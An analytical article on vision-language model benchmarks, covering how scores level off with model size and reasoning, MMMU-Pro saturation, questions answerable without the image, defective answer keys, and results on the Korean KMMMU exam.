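Above 8B, Qwen3-VL keeps the same vision encoder while its language model grows to 235B, and scores on visual perception tests mostly stop rising. On BLINK, a set of basic perception tasks such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera, the 235B model scores 70.7% without reasoning, hardly more than the 8B model. On HallusionBench, which checks for answers that conflict with the image, scores without reasoning are 61.5% at 30B-A3B, 63.8% at 32B and 63.2% at 235B. On VLMs Are Blind, which asks simple questions about shapes and lines, the 32B model scores 87.0% and the 235B model 80.4%.

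Reasoning often lowers these scores. The table compares the two versions of Qwen3-VL-235B with GPT-5 at its lowest and highest settings.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-235B without reasoning | Qwen3-VL-235B with reasoning | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 70.7 | 67.1 | 62.8 | 71.0 |
| OCRBench (out of 1,000) | 920 | 875 | 787 | 810 |
| VLMs Are Blind | 80.4 | 79.5 | 53.4 | 80.5 |
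| CountBench | 93.0 | 93.7 | 87.8 | 91.7 |
| HallusionBench | 63.2 | 66.7 | 53.7 | 65.7 |

With reasoning, Qwen3-VL-235B loses 3.6 points on BLINK and also loses points on OCRBench, which tests reading text. It loses between 2 and 5.4 points on four tests of marking where objects are in a picture or a room. It gains 3.5 points on HallusionBench and less than one point on counting.

GPT-5, by contrast, improves with reasoning in all five rows, including by 27 points on VLMs Are Blind. However, GPT-5 at minimal effort is an unusually weak baseline, and a score of 70.7% on BLINK without reasoning is almost as high as GPT-5's at high effort. Qwen3-VL's losses may also come from the separate training of its reasoning version rather than from longer reasoning itself, as Qwen3.5's much smaller loss on OCRBench suggests.

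GPT-5's gain on VLMs Are Blind is harder to dismiss. Counting where lines cross is a visual task, but a model can do it in steps, noting each crossing as it goes.

### Information that reaches the language model but goes unused

A flat score above 8B could mean that the encoder is limiting accuracy. The 2026 benchmark of solid objects offers a way to check. Most of its 13 tasks are about objects built from 10 to 15 colored blocks and drawn from two opposite sides. Without thinking, moving from Qwen3.5-0.8B to the 27B model raised accuracy by 18 to 42 points on six tasks, including whether an object fits in a box, how many colors it has and how it would look from another side. Accuracy on the other seven tasks changed by at most 6.4 points. The benefit of size therefore depends on the kind of visual judgment, even within one benchmark.

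The hardest task for the models was counting the blocks of each color. People got every count right 93.3% of the time, the best of 16 models 7.2%, and Qwen3.5-27B 3.0%. More thinking did not help the models count blocks. When researchers raised the thinking budgets of Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B from zero to 4,096 tokens, average accuracy rose from 49.0% to about 59% on the number of colors but fell from 37.4% to 19.8% on the total number of blocks. They also reviewed 44 chains of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer and found that the model had misread the image in 42 of them, often without ever correcting the mistake.

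A small separate network, called a probe, was trained to predict the counts from the visual tokens that enter Qwen3.5-27B's language model, and it recovered every count for 65.0% of the objects. The information therefore often reached the language model in a form that a simple network could use, but the model's answers almost never reflected it. Training the language model on 800 examples, with the encoder frozen, raised its score from 3.0% to 68.6%.

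The same model with the same encoder improved more than twentyfold, so neither the encoder nor the number of parameters was the main obstacle on this task. Some misreadings on expert exams may have a different cause. GPT-5's gains from larger images suggest that a faint digit in a scanned balance sheet, for example, may be lost before the language model receives anything.

The trained model still had trouble reasoning from images it could read. It could now usually count the colors, but when asked from the images which were most common, it was right 35.0% of the time. That rose to 74.2% when the researchers gave it its own counts as text.

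## Where gains stop, and whether the models or the tests are the cause

Larger size and reasoning mode both add less accuracy as models improve. The gains shrink toward the top of the Qwen3-VL size range, and several perception scores stay flat above 8B parameters. The test, the model or both can be the cause. If models already solve most of the questions, further progress hardly shows in the score. If a model can answer from the wording alone, a higher score may have little to do with the image. Some questions also require a skill that models have not gained so far from more parameters or longer reasoning.

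### MMMU-Pro is nearly full

Vals AI no longer runs MMMU-Pro on new models because scores have saturated. On its last leaderboard, dated September 1, 2026, Anthropic's models take the top three places. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 90.64%, Claude Opus 5 is less than a point behind at 89.88%, and Claude Fable 5 scores 89.31%. In late November, the highest score among the newest models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was still 89%. The two evaluators' scores aren't strictly comparable, but newer models don't seem to have raised the top score much.

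Twenty-five models on the Vals AI list score between 85% and 91%. Claude Fable 5.1 costs a hundred times as much per output token as GLM 5.3 Flash and scores 4.6 points higher. Google's Flash models rose from 87.63% to 89.08% over five releases, and Meta's Muse Spark fell from 87.40% to 86.13% over three. A score of 89% on about 1,700 questions has a standard error of about 0.75 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

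Even a real improvement looks small when accuracy is already high. On the Qwen3-VL grid, reasoning raised the 2B model's accuracy by 0.25 in log-odds. A gain of that size would raise accuracy from 50% to 56%, but only from 90% to 92%.

A flawless model would probably not score 100%. Yuan and colleagues found defects, such as wrong answer keys, in 1,569 of the 23,250 benchmark items they audited, or 6.7%. At a similar defect rate on MMMU-Pro, a flawless model would score about 93% if it lost every defective question and 97% if its answer matched the key on half of them. Claude Fable 5.1 may therefore be only three to six points from the practical maximum.

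Six models on the leaderboard also score above the human range that Vals AI quotes, 76.2% to 88.6%. Yue and colleagues measured that range on the original MMMU. For MMMU-Pro with four options, the format Vals AI describes, they estimate 75.4% to 88.6%. To make the estimate, they kept a student's original result where the student had written out the working, replaced the other answers with a random pick from the options, and assumed that the questions had not become harder. But MMMU-Pro leaves out questions that text-only models could answer, which were probably easier for people too, so the students might have scored somewhat lower on it. Practicing professionals might score higher than the college seniors they tested.

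Like MMMU-Pro, other benchmarks have many items that nearly every model gets right. On 49.7% of the items Yuan and colleagues audited, their twelve test models averaged above 90%. These items add the same marks to nearly every model's score, which makes a larger model or a higher effort setting look less useful than it is.

Saturation can't explain why Qwen3-VL levels off, though. Its largest version scores 68% to 69% on MMMU-Pro, about 20 points below the top, so it still had plenty of room to improve.

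Models still score well below the maximum on some newer image tests. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 tasks in which models interpret scientific images, using tools to run code and inspect the image. Each model attempts every task three times and gets credit only if all three answers are right. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 64%, or 103 tasks. The scoring rule explains part of the gap to 90%. If a model's attempts at a task are independent, a score of 64% means that its accuracy on a single try is between 64% and 86% (the cube root of 0.64). Using the tools more often doesn't reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 makes 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scores only one point higher, 60% compared with 59%.

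### Right answers without the image

Other scores are hard to interpret because models can get them without the image. The five models that Yuan and colleagues tested on text alone averaged 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams. One MMMU question shows a cartoon and asks which group gave the strongest support to the Grange, "represented by the standing figure in the cartoon". Llama-3-70B, a text-only model, identified the Grange as a farmers' organization and chose Western farmers.

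Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks with and without the images. They did not tell the models that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. For every model on every benchmark, the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them.

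Asadi and colleagues gave models a separate set of 200 questions with no image attached. On average, the models described visual details more than 60% of the time, as if they had seen an image. When asked for the number on a license plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate, BYR 3342.

For three of the models, Asadi and colleagues report how many of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions each answered correctly without images. The table shows these counts as percentages. The last column gives accuracy with images on the 428 questions that none of the three answered correctly without them.

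| Model | With images | Without images | Added by images | With images, 428 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 28.1 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 18.4 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 72.8 |

The scores without images include lucky guesses. Asadi and colleagues describe their version of MMMU-Pro as having four options, so a model that knew nothing would still get about 25%. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Then

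score = k + (1 − k) / 4, so k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

After correction, the estimated share of questions that Gemini 3 Pro knows (k) is 26% without images and 75% with them. The figures are 31% and 68% for GPT-5.1, and 33% and 57% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Images therefore contribute more than text for the first two models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models depend on images more than the raw scores suggest, but they still appear to know the answers to between a quarter and a third of the questions without them.

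Guessing also affects the reduced set of 428 questions. If three models guess independently on a question that needs its image, at least one of them will be right 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³), and the question will drop out. Allowing for this, about 1,010 of the 1,730 questions would need the image. If the three models always made the same guess, only a quarter of the questions that need the image would drop out, and the total would be about 570. So between a third and three-fifths of MMMU-Pro probably tests what it is meant to test.

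MMMU-Pro was filtered to remove questions that models could answer from the text alone, but the models used for filtering date from 2024, and later models know more. The questions have also been public for years, so some may have entered training data. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two medical and microscopy tests, and their MMMU-Pro prompt named the benchmark too. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects than when they left the image out without saying so. An audit that tells the model the image is missing will underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

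Raw counts can also exaggerate the problem. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on MMStar, whose makers had selected questions that need their images. On 20.2% of the questions, the models were exactly as accurate without the image as with it. When the researchers shuffled the no-image results among the questions, 17.0% still matched, so chance could explain all but about three points. Of the 303 questions that matched before shuffling, all three models got 164 wrong both with and without the image, and only 26 were answered correctly by all three without it.

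### How text-only answers distort the gains

A larger model stores more facts, so it recognizes more answers from the wording. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to rule out options that don't fit together. Both can raise an exam score even if the model reads images no better.

In a hypothetical exam of 100 questions, a well-informed reader could answer 40 from the text alone. A small model gets 20 of those 40 right and 24 of the other 60. A larger model gets 32 and 27. The score rises from 44% to 59%, but 12 of the 15 added points come from questions that don't need the image.

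There is some direct evidence that reasoning has this effect. Asadi and colleagues found that extended thinking raised accuracy in every case, with or without images. Text-only answers can also change how models compare. GPT-5.1 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points on all of MMMU-Pro, but they are about level on the 428 remaining questions.

MMGist allows a broader check because Yuan and colleagues report each model's average score before and after filtering. The table shows the gain in points from using a larger model or from thinking.

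| Comparison | All 23,250 items | Filtered 7,262 items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B to 31B | 22.3 | 23.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B to 38B | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B to 27B | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 mini to GPT-5 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Kimi-VL, ordinary to thinking | 6.1 | 0.2 |

Filtering barely changes the gains from size among the open models, so text-only answers don't seem to have created them. But two effects may be canceling out, because filtering removes both text-answerable items, which can inflate a gain, and saturated items, which dilute it. GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 mini doubles, but GPT-5 mini was one of the five models in the text-only filter, so the filter removed questions it was good at. Kimi-VL's gain from thinking almost disappears, but this result comes from one small model, whose two versions are the only open pair on MMGist that separates thinking from size.

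Filtering affected the expert exams most, lowering the 27 models' average score on the MMMU and MMMU-Pro items from 72.9% to 40.3%. The models' ranking on MMGist as a whole hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the old and new scores. The older benchmarks are therefore mostly reliable for comparing models, but their absolute scores are much too high.

Yuan and colleagues report that filtering made MMGist 78% better at separating models. Their measure is the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by the average score. Filtering lowered the average by 20 points, which raises this ratio, while the standard deviation grew by only about a fifth.

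### Questions with wrong or ambiguous answers

A faulty answer key can make a question look impossible. Yuan and colleagues' audit found 695 items, out of 23,250, that none of its twelve models solved. Reviewers found that 27.8% of these, about 190, were defective. The remaining 500 or so appear to be genuinely hard. Five models screened the suspicious items before people reviewed them, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that these models may miss the same defects and that another panel might have judged some items differently.

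One way to find wrong answer keys is to look for questions on which all the models give the same answer and it differs from the key. Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 such questions among MMStar's 1,500, most often in the perception categories. They treat these questions only as candidates for human review, because models tend to make the same mistakes. When two of their models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% expected if their errors were unrelated.

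Questions with several images can sometimes be answered without combining them. *ASTERISM* (2026), an audit of 32,688 items from 19 public benchmarks, found that 21.2% could be answered from a single image and another 3.0% from the question alone. A further 6.0% were ambiguous or unanswerable, 2.1% had a labeling or scoring error, and 0.5% were duplicates. In all, about a third did not test reasoning across images. MMMU-Pro questions can include up to seven images, so some may allow the same shortcut.

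### Technical labels and rule-finding puzzles

KMMMU's Arts & Design and General questions are the clearest cases where the models, as well as the test, hold scores down. The table shows Qwen3-VL's accuracy on both sets of questions, with and without reasoning.

| Qwen3-VL | Arts & Design, without | Arts & Design, with | General, without | General, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 24.05 | not tested | 8.67 | not tested |
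| 4B | 25.32 | not tested | 13.28 | not tested |
| 8B | 25.74 | not tested | 13.82 | not tested |
| 30B-A3B | 28.27 | 24.68 | 13.55 | 21.54 |
| 32B | 27.43 | 25.74 | 22.76 | 20.05 |
| 235B-A22B | 25.32 | 22.36 | 24.66 | 30.08 |

In Arts & Design, without reasoning, the 235B Qwen3-VL model scores 1.3 points higher than the 2B model, and reasoning lowers the score at all three sizes where Lee and colleagues tested it. All 17 open models, including Gemma 3, Llama 4 and the Korean models, score between 22% and 30%, close to chance. With only 79 questions, the standard error is about five points, which could hide a modest gain but not one as large as Qwen3-VL's 44-point gain in Math & Stats.

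Lee and colleagues trace many of the Arts & Design failures to wrong technical labels, such as confusing a cutting line with the line that marks a revolved section, and suggest training on more specialized material. KMMMU's filtering probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because it keeps a question only if four models picked a wrong option, which favors questions where a wrong option is a similar technical term.

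Scores in the General category are low, but they still improve with model size and reasoning. Without reasoning, Qwen3-VL gains 16 points from 2B to 235B, and reasoning adds 5.4 points at the largest size. But blind guessing on the multiple-choice questions would earn about 18% of the category's marks, so even a score of 30.08% is only about 12 points better than guessing.

One of the Korea Linguistics Olympiad puzzles in this category pairs diagrams with expressions in Shanghainese, a Chinese language, and the solver must find the expressions that match new diagrams. Qwen3-VL-235B wrote a long analysis and matched some surface patterns, but it made up rules for the rest and got the answer wrong. Solving the puzzle required testing each rule against every example, which the model didn't do despite writing out more steps.

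The 27 models average 22.5% on Visual Logic, the puzzle category in MMGist, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores 40.4%. These low scores are partly by design, since some of the puzzles come from ZeroBench, whose title calls it an impossible benchmark for contemporary models. Neither leaked answers nor saturation explains them, since the average was only 31.1% before any filtering.

Size helps with these puzzles. Gemma 4's score rises from 11.7% at E2B to 27.7% at 31B, but that 16-point gain is its smallest in the seven categories, compared with 42 points in the spatial category. Higher reasoning effort added four points for the five closed models that Yuan and colleagues tested. Qwen3.5-4B scores 21.0% and InternVL3.5-38B, with more than nine times the parameters, scores 20.3%, so developers' choices may matter as much as size. Yuan and colleagues suggest that skills like this need targeted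 training data or different training objectives.

### Closed models on KMMMU-Adv

Lee and colleagues gave nine closed or commercially hosted models the 627 hardest KMMMU questions between December 29, 2025 and January 1, 2026.

| Model | All of KMMMU-Adv | Arts & Design | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.42 | 50.67 | 27.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.14 | 48.00 | 21.93 |
| GPT-5 | 30.57 | 20.00 | 24.56 |
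| Grok 4 | 25.44 | 28.00 | 18.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.51 | 28.00 | 21.93 |
| GPT-5 mini | 21.32 | 14.67 | 17.54 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.78 | 26.67 | 9.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.55 | 16.00 | 12.28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 15.15 | 20.00 | 4.39 |

Judging by the scores, this subset has only 25 Arts & Design questions, so each figure has a standard error of about ten points. The two Gemini models' lead over GPT-5 is still too large to be chance. The General subject remains hard for every model. Gemini 3 Pro scores 27% on it and between 46% and 62% in the other eight subjects.

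Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters and comes last, so size alone doesn't explain the ranking. The choice of questions may have hurt some developers more than others. GPT-5 nano was one of the three models whose wrong answers determined which questions KMMMU-Adv includes, and GPT-5 probably shares some of its mistakes. Gemma 3 27B was another of the three, and two Gemini 2.5 models were used to filter the full exam. Google's models therefore faced a similar handicap, but they still lead.

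On the Vals AI leaderboard for MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro is six points ahead of GPT-5 (87.51% against 81.50%). On KMMMU-Adv it is 22 points ahead. Some of the difference must come from Korean knowledge and the way Lee and colleagues picked the questions, but a six-point lead can clearly mask a much larger one when scores are near the maximum. OpenAI and Google have both released newer generations since these tests, so the 52.42% score reflects models as of the start of 2026.
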